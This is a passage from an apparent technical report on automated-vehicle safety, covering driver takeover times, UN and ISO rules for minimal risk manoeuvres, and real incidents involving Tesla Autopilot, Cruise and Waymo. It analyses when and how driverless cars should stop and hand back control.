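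Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Where studies compared two conditions directly, these were some of the average differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
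| Holding a device instead of not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| A sound added or used instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

Each of the figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

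Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care. The 2.72-second average comes largely from urgent situations, so it partly reflects how little time the experimenters allowed.

The meta-analysis includes a statistical model that can combine several of these effects. Its baseline is a Level 3 user who is doing a visual task without holding a device and hears an urgent request on a road where no other traffic affects their decision. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for this person. It works with logarithms, so each additional factor multiplies the time. A handheld device multiplies it by e^0.231, or 1.26, and traffic that the driver has to take into account by e^0.182, or 1.20. Together they give

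2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 s

At 30 m/s, a car travels 33 metres in the extra 1.1 seconds. In the low-sun case, a rule against handheld devices would save more distance than most refinements of the warning. Zhang and colleagues also recommend banning handheld tasks wherever takeovers may be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

None of the 18 variables in the meta-analysis describes visibility, so it can't be used to estimate how much longer a takeover takes in glare or fog. Glare probably affects the "understand" step most. A dazzled driver may grip the wheel as quickly as anyone else but still not see the lorry. Their takeover time will look normal if they brake as soon as the car prompts them to, but it may be much longer if they first try to see why.

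### Unhurried takeovers and the slowest drivers

Many handovers are routine, such as those at the end of an approved motorway section. Eriksson and Stanton found little research on these because most experiments had tested emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), they therefore measured how long people take to resume control when nothing is wrong. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without another task, and received takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

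At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The figure shows how much time a system has to allow if users are to take over in their own time. It does not measure how quickly people can take over, because the slowest person was under no pressure and might have reacted much faster to an alarm. Eriksson and Stanton recommend that designers work from the range of takeover times instead of the average.

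The same applies more strongly to emergencies, because the drivers who respond too late are the ones who crash. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation. Conditions that raise the average therefore also tend to make takeover times more variable, which delays the slowest drivers by more than the average.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, which a log-normal distribution imitates. For a mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of drivers who take longer than T seconds is

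P(late) = 1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ), with σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares two invented groups, one with twice the mean and standard deviation of the other.

| Time available | Late, with a mean of 3 s and SD of 1.5 s | Late, with a mean of 6 s and SD of 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 56% |
| 7 s | 2% | 29% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 9% |
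| 15 s | 0.01% | 1.5% |

When drivers have ten seconds to take over, doubling their average response time from three seconds to six makes a late response about 35 times as likely. Ten seconds is generous for the faster group, so developers who tested only those drivers might wrongly expect it to be generous for customers who respond like the slower group.

Even this model is probably too optimistic about extreme cases, because a smooth curve fitted to people who were awake doesn't describe a sleeping user. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from such cases, and that their analysis cannot support inferences about crash likelihood or a general rule for how much warning is safe.

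### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car on the road or a test track. Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency safely, but participants may react more slowly because they know they cannot be hurt, and may also react faster because they know they are being watched and that something will probably happen within the hour. Zhang and colleagues think simulator results may be right about the direction of an effect even when the reaction times are wrong.

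Participants also lack a real owner's experience. Someone who has used the system every day for a year without an emergency may trust it more than an experimenter's instructions could make them, and so respond more slowly. The same person may also have had dozens of routine handovers, and practice makes people faster. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

Average takeover times can leave out drivers who never respond. If 18 of 20 people respond after three seconds and two never respond, a study may report an average of three seconds, because those two have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues say that this sometimes happened and that it makes the published averages too low.

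Simulators are especially poor at reproducing low sun. A projector can show a white patch on a screen, but it cannot dazzle drivers as the sun does, so their eyes do not have to recover when they look up from a dark tablet. Tests on a closed track with real low sun and a soft dummy vehicle would be more realistic, but they would depend on the weather and could run only briefly each evening.

Research on warning time has not settled the question either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) systematically reviews how developers can determine a sufficient time budget. Liang's 2025 preprint of the review cites the 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies as finding that longer budgets generally improve takeover performance. But the meta-analysis measured only takeover time, and the claim about performance comes from its introduction, which cites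 an earlier review of eleven studies. The claim is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the preprint's citation suggests.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to keep driving after it issues a takeover request, or transition demand. The system may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the system may begin an MRM once at least ten seconds have passed since the demand started.

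After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the MRM may begin immediately. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver or for the ten seconds to pass.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 17 studies that described it as adequate. According to another review, anything below seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver. On these figures, most people who are awake would probably act in time, but the 25.7-second takeover shows that some would not. An MRM that starts while someone is still putting away a laptop is an inconvenience or a moderate risk, but it does not necessarily lead to a crash.

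The rule limits how soon the car may stop waiting for the driver to respond. It does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before the hazard, so it is weaker than it sounds. A car travelling at 30 m/s in low sun reaches a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead in 6.7 seconds, and detecting the glare takes some of that time. In that case, only the requirement to brake for an imminent collision helps, and a system that relies on the blinded camera cannot meet it.

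The exception for severe failures probably does not help either, because a camera in low sun has not failed. The system therefore has to keep driving for up to ten seconds, or 300 metres, with whatever its sensors still detect. The permission to slow down is the most useful part of the rule in low sun, because it allows the gentle braking that reduced the total from 225 to 189 metres.

Allowing ten seconds also does not ensure that the driver takes over well. A driver who takes hold of the wheel after four seconds ends the transition demand, whether or not they have seen the lorry. In some cases the regulation requires checks that the driver is attentive, but a camera can detect that the driver is looking at the road but not what they have understood.

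### Confusion about who is driving

In a study for the Dutch government, a team from the research organisation TNO drove a BMW 7 Series with the Level 3 Personal Pilot on motorways around Düsseldorf. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report two takeovers that did not go as the driver expected.

In the first case, Personal Pilot had been active for only a few seconds when the slow traffic ahead sped up and took the car outside its operating conditions. The car issued a takeover request without the advance warning and countdown that the team had expected from the manual. According to the manual, the car can skip that stage if the situation requires it. The driver saw the gap ahead growing and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. He was touching the steering wheel without gripping it, and in Level 3 mode the pedals have no effect unless the car detects a firm hold. He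 regained control once he gripped the wheel.

The car behaved as UN Regulation No. 157 requires, under which pressing the accelerator ends automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The requirement makes sense, because otherwise pressing the pedal by accident could leave nobody steering. But for a moment the driver believed he had taken over while the system was still driving. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could respond to the pedal with a spoken prompt to grip the wheel, which would keep the protection and remove most of the confusion.

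That error was harmless because the traffic was moving away. If he had needed to brake in the same position, the car might not have responded to that pedal either, according to the team's reading of the manual. A simulator study that recorded the first pedal press would have scored this as a quick takeover.

The second case is similar to the roadworks example, except that the car detected the roadworks. It was driving at about 25 km/h when the head-up display showed a message that Personal Pilot would end soon, without a countdown. The driver took it for an early reminder, but a takeover request suddenly followed, with a sound and flashing lights. He was watching the road and responded promptly. Someone looking at a phone might have missed the first message and lost the benefit of the early detection.

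Van der Ploeg and colleagues estimate that a Level 3 system may give only five to ten seconds, perhaps less, between the request and the end of automation. That is hard to reconcile with the ten-second rule, unless they mean cases such as a severe failure. The BMW manual does not give the interval, so the owner cannot know how long it is. Van der Ploeg and colleagues also point out that a driver often cannot see the reason for a request, such as a degraded sensor.

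These are anecdotes from a few test drives. Other drivers on the same trips took over without trouble when they did not need the pedals. The anecdotes are useful because they come from a production car in real traffic and two weaknesses appeared so quickly. The team had traced each message between the car and the driver beforehand to list the possible misunderstandings, but still could not say how to find all of them.

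Studies of Level 2 cars have found mode confusion more systematically. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe three on-road studies:

- Endsley (2017) kept a record of six months with a Tesla Model S, in which mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for the automation was just below the one for the indicators, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lane.
- Banks and colleagues (2018) found that drivers often assumed the wrong mode even though they were alert and motivated to stay in control.
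- Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed people who thought a Tesla was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing nothing. They often noticed only when a researcher asked or the car behaved oddly.

None of these episodes led to a hazard, perhaps because the participants were paying more attention than usual. Researchers also struggle to measure mode confusion, since tiredness or distraction can delay a reaction too. In a virtual-reality simulator, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV paused the drive and asked participants which mode they thought the car was in. This distinguishes confusion from other causes of a slow reaction, but the pause prevents researchers from seeing what a confused driver would have done next.

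### When Level 2 hands back control without notice

At Level 2 the ten-second rule does not apply, and the system can return control without a warning period. In theory this is harmless, because a supervising driver is already watching the road and understands the situation, and so only has to act. In the model from the meta-analysis, changing the baseline from Level 3 to Level 2 reduces the average takeover time only from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds.

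The US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated Tesla's Autopilot, an older Level 2 system than FSD. Its *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened engineering analysis EA22-002 on 8 June 2022, covers 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. The cars' own measures had mostly indicated that these drivers were attentive. All 11 cars had detected hands on the wheel, and nine had given no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash. Four of those nine gave no alert at all during that period of Autopilot use.

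The cars were already heading for stationary vehicles when Autopilot disengaged, and staying engaged for another second would not have changed their course, so the figures do not support blaming the crashes on the late disengagement. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half the crashes, and that may have ended Autopilot's control. A late disengagement also does not remove a crash from the record, since NHTSA counted these as Autopilot crashes.

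A disengagement that late also cannot have prevented these crashes. At 108 km/h with 30 metres left, even a driver who braked at 6 m/s² the instant the system disengaged would still hit the obstacle at about 84 km/h. The disengagement had no value as a safety measure in these crashes, and it would be wrong to count it as a fallback that the driver failed to use.

The full eight seconds before the crash matter more than the final second. At 108 km/h, a driver who saw the scene eight seconds away could wait 5.5 seconds before braking and still stop. A takeover request at that point would probably have reached most drivers in time for them to stop. But the system could only have issued one if it had detected the hazard or its own uncertainty about it, and apparently it did neither until the end. The nine low-visibility crashes under FSD also raise the question of whether alerts came too late.

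NHTSA's later and larger review, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), also points to inattention. In 59 of 109 crashes with suitable data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for more than ten. In 82% of 135 crashes, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged, and Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. Like the FSD crash data, these figures leave out drivers who noticed the hazard in time, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

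The review also includes 55 crashes that appear to involve mode confusion. The driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it, by turning the wheel a little too hard. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. A distracted person needs about that long to notice a problem and respond, and these drivers received no takeover request.

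By contrast, other manufacturers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested suspend lane centring when the driver steers, then resume it without further action from the driver. A small steering correction therefore does not become an unannounced handover, and drivers have less reason to keep their hands still.

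## Stopping without a human driver

If the Level 3 user in the low-sun case never responds, or if a Level 4 car has no driver to ask, the car has to stop by itself. In a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), it goes through these steps:

1. Choose a place to stop, such as its own lane, the hard shoulder or a car park.
2. Check that it can get there with the sensors that still work.
3. Warn other drivers with the hazard lights or an indicator.
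4. Slow down, and change lane if necessary.
5. Stop and hold the brake.
6. Call for help, and keep warning other traffic until someone moves the car.

The better stopping place is usually farther away. At 108 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in its own lane after 113 metres. To stop on the hard shoulder, a car that slows at 2 m/s² for three seconds, takes five seconds to change lane at constant speed and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 273 metres.

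In low sun, this difference could decide whether the car hits the lorry. If the lorry is 200 metres ahead when the glare begins and the car needs two seconds to recognise the glare, a car that then immediately stops in its lane ends up 27 metres short of the lorry. A car heading for the shoulder would reach the lorry about halfway through its lane change. Stopping in lane avoids the collision only because the car doesn't first wait ten seconds for a driver.

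### Three types of stop

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), classifies these manoeuvres for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest types.

| Type | Name | What the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight stop | Brakes, and little or no steering towards a lane |
| 2 | In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and an estimate of where the lane goes |
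| 3 | Road shoulder stop | All of that, plus a view of the shoulder and of traffic in any lane it crosses |

The third column is an inference from the names. ISO registered a project for a second part, on the shoulder stop, in August 2024.

A straight stop suits a car that can no longer detect its lane, but it works only on a fairly straight road. A car that travels straight for a distance *d* on a bend of radius *R* ends up about d²/(2R) to the side of its original position in the lane. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car stopping from 108 km/h would end up 6.3 metres to the side, or nearly two lane widths. From 60 km/h, it would be only 0.6 metres. The low-sun car has just entered a bend, so a straight stop could take it into the next lane or off the road.

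Two omissions limit the standard's usefulness for SOTIF. It doesn't cover how a car detects failures and decides to start an MRM because, according to ISO, so many situations can call for one and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. It also leaves out the safety requirements that belong to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A car could therefore pass every test of the in-lane stop but fail to start one in glare.

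### What Regulation No. 157 requires

The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping on motorways are more specific about where the car stops. They list an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, a strip beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane as possible stopping areas. The car must choose the one that reduces risk most, given circumstances such as the traffic, the weather and any system failure. A system that can't change lanes during an MRM may stop where it is, but the rules cap its speed at 60 km/h.

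The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. During a lane change, the indicator replaces them to show other drivers which way the car is going. The car may brake harder than the usual limit of 4 m/s² only very briefly, for example to jolt the driver into paying attention, or after a severe failure. Once it has stopped, it may move off again only after manual input.

A lane change normally can't begin in the first three seconds. The car may go earlier if the shoulder is about to end, or if the change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. It also has to check behind. If its sensors detect nothing there, it must assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond their range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The view it needs is then

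R = Δv·B + Δv²/(2A) + v·C

where v is the car's own speed, Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going, B is the time before that vehicle brakes, A is how hard it brakes, and C is the gap in seconds that must remain. An ordinary lane change uses A = 3.0 m/s², B = 0.4 s and C = 1.0 s. For an MRM towards a slower lane, the values can be 3.7 m/s², zero and 0.5 s, provided that the car has indicated for at least three seconds and has already begun to move across. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, this gives:

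| The car's own speed | Clear view behind for an ordinary lane change | Clear view behind during an MRM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 81 m | 51 m |
| 80 km/h | 113 m | 78 m |
| 60 km/h | 156 m | 113 m |

The MRM values allow more risk to the vehicle behind so that the car can get out of the lane. Slowing down gives the car more time to deal with whatever is ahead, but the table shows that it also has to see farther back before it may leave its lane. Moving onto the hard shoulder requires less visibility to the rear, because the car may assume that anything there is travelling at 80 km/h at most. At 60 km/h, the car needs to see only about 13 metres back.

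### Using sensors that are already in doubt

The car begins an MRM because its perception may be unreliable, but it needs perception to carry out the manoeuvre. How serious this is depends on which part of its perception has failed. If the sun is straight ahead, the rear and side cameras may still work because they point away from it, so the car could check the next lane for traffic. But it can't check whether a broken-down van is standing on the shoulder it is about to use.

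Developers can reduce this dependence by preparing the stop in advance. While the view is clear, the car can work out a stopping path several times a second and store the latest one. If the camera then fails, the car follows the stored path. But that path accounts only for what the car had detected when it worked it out. If the bend still hid the lorry when the glare began, the path may run into it.

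At the roadworks the camera image is sharp, but there are two sets of lines, so a car that is to stop in its lane can't identify that lane with certainty. Where markings are missing, the regulation requires the car to follow a suitable path given the traffic and the road, but it has no rule for markings that contradict each other.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between the attainable and the expected minimal risk condition. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach with all its present limits, including those of the automation. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the automation's limits. If the low-sun car has working brakes and steering and there is an empty shoulder beside it, the expected condition is a stop on that shoulder, but the attainable one may be a stop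 in the lane.

SAE's definition corresponds to the attainable condition, which seems too lenient for a safety case. Under this definition, a car with worse sensors has an easier target, and a car that can only brake in its lane always reaches its minimal risk condition. The gap between the two conditions is a functional insufficiency of the fallback, and developers should analyse it as one.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" doesn't make the term clearer. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, first defined the term as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". A new version five months later described the aim only as reducing the risk of a crash.

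### How dangerous is a stopped car?

The closest thing to crash data on automated stops comes from breakdowns. In *Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles*, Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues (2021) estimated that crashes involving disabled vehicles kill more than 500 people and injure about 14,000 in the United States each year. These totals show that a stationary car can be dangerous, but we can't calculate the risk of a single stop from them without knowing how many breakdowns occur.

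A rough model shows what the risk depends on. If *n* vehicles approach the stopped car and each has a probability *q* of hitting it, the chance of at least one collision is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour. These values of *q* are invented:

| Situation | Vehicles approaching | q | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In lane, good visibility, 20 minutes | 400 | 1 in 20,000 | 2% |
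| In lane, good visibility, 5 minutes | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |
| In lane, low sun, 20 minutes | 400 | 1 in 2,000 | 18% |
| On the shoulder, good visibility, 20 minutes | 400 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.2% |

The model is crude. Once a few drivers have stopped behind the car, they shield it, and the danger moves to the end of the queue. Still, two results would probably hold with better data: the time until someone removes the car matters about as much as how it stopped, and low sun makes any stop in a lane much more dangerous.

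### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind.

The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition. A US vote in favour doesn't make the rules US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of a regulation, but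 can give notice that it is unable to do so.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives a date about a month after adoption, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives January 2027. The later date is probably more reliable because it comes from the secretary of the working party behind the proposal.

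The rules separate features that need a fallback user from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if a fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the car has to reach a *mitigated risk condition*. This is the new, more accurate name for the minimal risk condition. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, present a safety case and monitor their cars in use. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules relied on these requirements more than on pass/fail tests.

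The text is less specific than Regulation No. 157 about the stop. It sets out when a car must reach the condition, but not how, or what the end state should be. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car would be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The examples range from stopping in lane to leaving the motorway and finding the nearest parking space. This freedom makes sense because the rules have to cover both motorway cars and city taxis, but it leaves manufacturers with the hard choice of how and where the car should stop, which they must justify in their safety case.

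Reporting also has a gap. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a paper in which SAE points out that this duty doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. It also doesn't cover conflicts with other traffic while the car is in that condition. A car that stopped across the exit of a fire station would therefore not count as a failure under this duty, although another reporting duty might cover it.

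China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721:2026, goes further by requiring a Level 3 system to be able to change lane during the manoeuvre when the user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

All these rules treat a stop out of traffic as better than a stop in lane. A crash in San Francisco shows how acting on that preference can injure someone. The main accounts are two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, commissioned both and published them in January 2024.

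A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

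Exponent found that the second movement occurred because the software registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The programmed response to a minor side impact was to pull out of traffic. A camera on the left of the car captured the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

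The first impact was probably very hard to avoid, as another car had just thrown her into the lane. But the dragging came from a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and the car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was. The car chose a sensible place to stop but failed the second of the six steps, because its check of the way there left out the person under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a collision like this one. In the recall filing, the company estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under the 3/*n* bound used for test distances, ruling out such a rate by road testing would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash. Analysis was a more realistic way to find the problem, because STPA's guidewords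 should lead analysts to list "the car pulls over while someone is underneath it" as a command given when it is unsafe.

The remedy has drawbacks too. A car that never moves after a collision will sometimes block a lane over a scratched bumper, and it will need help more often. Blocking the lane seems acceptable, since it is usually a smaller harm and someone can clear the lane.

### Remote assistance

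Help usually comes first from a remote assistant, an employee who looks at the car's camera images and responds to its requests for help. The assistant might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked van. The automation still does the driving, which limits the harm a slow connection can do. If the assistant's response arrives two seconds late, the stopped car waits two seconds longer, whereas a car driven remotely at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres while its driver relied on old images.

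The new UN rules largely don't cover remote assistance. It is among the topics that the drafting group postponed because the original texts don't address them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Remote assistance works well as long as few cars need it at once. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, each needs help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, about seven assistants are busy, so a team of 20 has about 13 free.

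Now suppose something happens that makes each car ask after every six minutes of driving. Twenty assistants can answer at most 2,400 questions an hour. Each answer buys a car six minutes of driving, so on average only

2,400 × 0.1 = 240

cars are moving, and the other 560 are waiting. The average wait is 560/2,400 of an hour, or 14 minutes. Doubling the team to 40 would still leave 320 cars waiting, for four minutes each. The company would need more than 60 assistants to clear the queue, nine times as many as an ordinary hour keeps busy, and it can't find them in a few minutes.

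### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. A few days later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a post describing what its cars did during the outage.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers must, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it proceeds. Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service, directed cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in stages.

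Each request was defensible on its own, because a junction with dead signals and impatient drivers is dangerous and waiting a few seconds for a second opinion does little harm. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution in the early days of its service and was now adapting them to its current scale. The waits caused little trouble when the fleet was small, but nobody seems to have worked out how much disruption they would cause when hundreds of cars asked at once.

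Waymo said it would send its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency plans. The first change addresses the cause by reducing the number of requests for human confirmation. It also makes the cars more likely to drive on when uncertain, so Waymo needs evidence that they handle dark junctions well without that confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence, though Waymo didn't say in its post how many involved human confirmation.

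### When one cause stops many cars

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when a single event defeats several parts at once. Disengagement has the same weakness because the cars in a fleet share software, maps, a mobile network and often weather. In a correlated disengagement, one of these makes many cars stop together.

An analysis of one vehicle can't reveal the risk that many cars will stop at once. If each car in a city's fleet of 1,000 stops unexpectedly once every 10,000 hours, and the stops are independent, the city has about one stop every ten hours. If all 1,000 cars stop together once every 10,000 hours, this happens only about once in 14 months, but it could close the city centre. The rate per car is the same in both cases, and so is the rate per kilometre that a developer would compare with an acceptance criterion.

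Whether cars stop independently or from a shared cause matters most to people who depend on having an alternative route. Suppose a fire engine has three possible routes, and stopped cars block each one 0.1% of the time. All three are blocked one time in a billion if the blockages are independent, but one time in a thousand if a single cause always blocks them together.

This also changes the decision rule for disengaging. In the break-even calculation, *h*, the harm of a disengagement, depended on the traffic around one car. In a fleet, it also depends on how many other cars have just stopped nearby, which is information the car may not have, so a threshold that is right for the first car to stop at a dark junction may be wrong for the fiftieth.

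Low sun can cause a milder form of the same problem. It affects every westbound car on a given bend within the same quarter of an hour. If the cars are all the same model, with the same camera and threshold, several may stop within a few hundred metres of one another, in front of human drivers squinting into the sun. A software update that makes the glare monitor slightly more sensitive could have a similar effect everywhere at once.

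In an earlier case, in August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and held up traffic. Cruise said crowds at a music festival several kilometres away had overloaded the mobile network that its cars used to reach remote staff. If so, the same overload stopped the cars and cut them off from remote help, so more staff would not have solved the problem.

Developers can look for such causes by identifying what all their cars have in common, then test how the whole fleet responds as well as how a single car does. Useful measures include a limit on how many cars may wait in one area, a default action for when no answer comes, and gradual release of updates. The UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises gives examples of a single car joining a motorway or waiting to turn.

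### Fire engines and ambulances

A stopped car does the most harm when it blocks an emergency response. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The list was a count of complaints and didn't include how often human drivers do the same or how long each incident delayed crews.

Even a single case can be hard to settle. That month, fire department staff reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a man who had been hit by a bus and later died. Cruise disputed this, saying that one car had left the scene promptly and that the company's video showed an open lane beside the other. Both sides agreed that a car had stopped and stayed where it was, which meets the definition of a minimal risk condition.

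A firefighter can shout at a human driver who is blocking a fire engine to move, but a driverless car needs some substitute. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal for the UN guidance to let manufacturers respond to police or fire crews through remote staff, or by allowing the officer to drive the car. California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and let officials order driverless cars out of an area electronically. Both approaches depend on a working connection, which may be unavailable during a large fire or a power cut.

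### The case for stopping anyway

Operators argue that stopping by mistake is still usually safer than driving on by mistake. A moving car that misjudges the road can kill someone within seconds, whereas a stopped car gives other people time to react, and most stops cause only a delay. If a company punished its engineers for every blocked lane, its cars would end up driving on when they should stop, much as California's disengagement counts gave test drivers an incentive to wait before taking over.

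Waymo's crash record is some evidence that its cars' stops don't cause many serious collisions with the cars themselves. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles without a driver to human benchmarks for the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The Waymo count includes crashes in which someone drives into a stationary Waymo.

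The crash statistics can't settle the question. They leave out a delayed ambulance, because it involves no contact with the car, and most of the miles they cover were on city streets. A driver who fails to notice a stopped car there might hit it at 40 km/h, but on a motorway the speed could be 130 km/h, with more than ten times the energy. Stopping in lane whenever in doubt may therefore be a good policy for a taxi in San Francisco but a bad one for the car in low sun.
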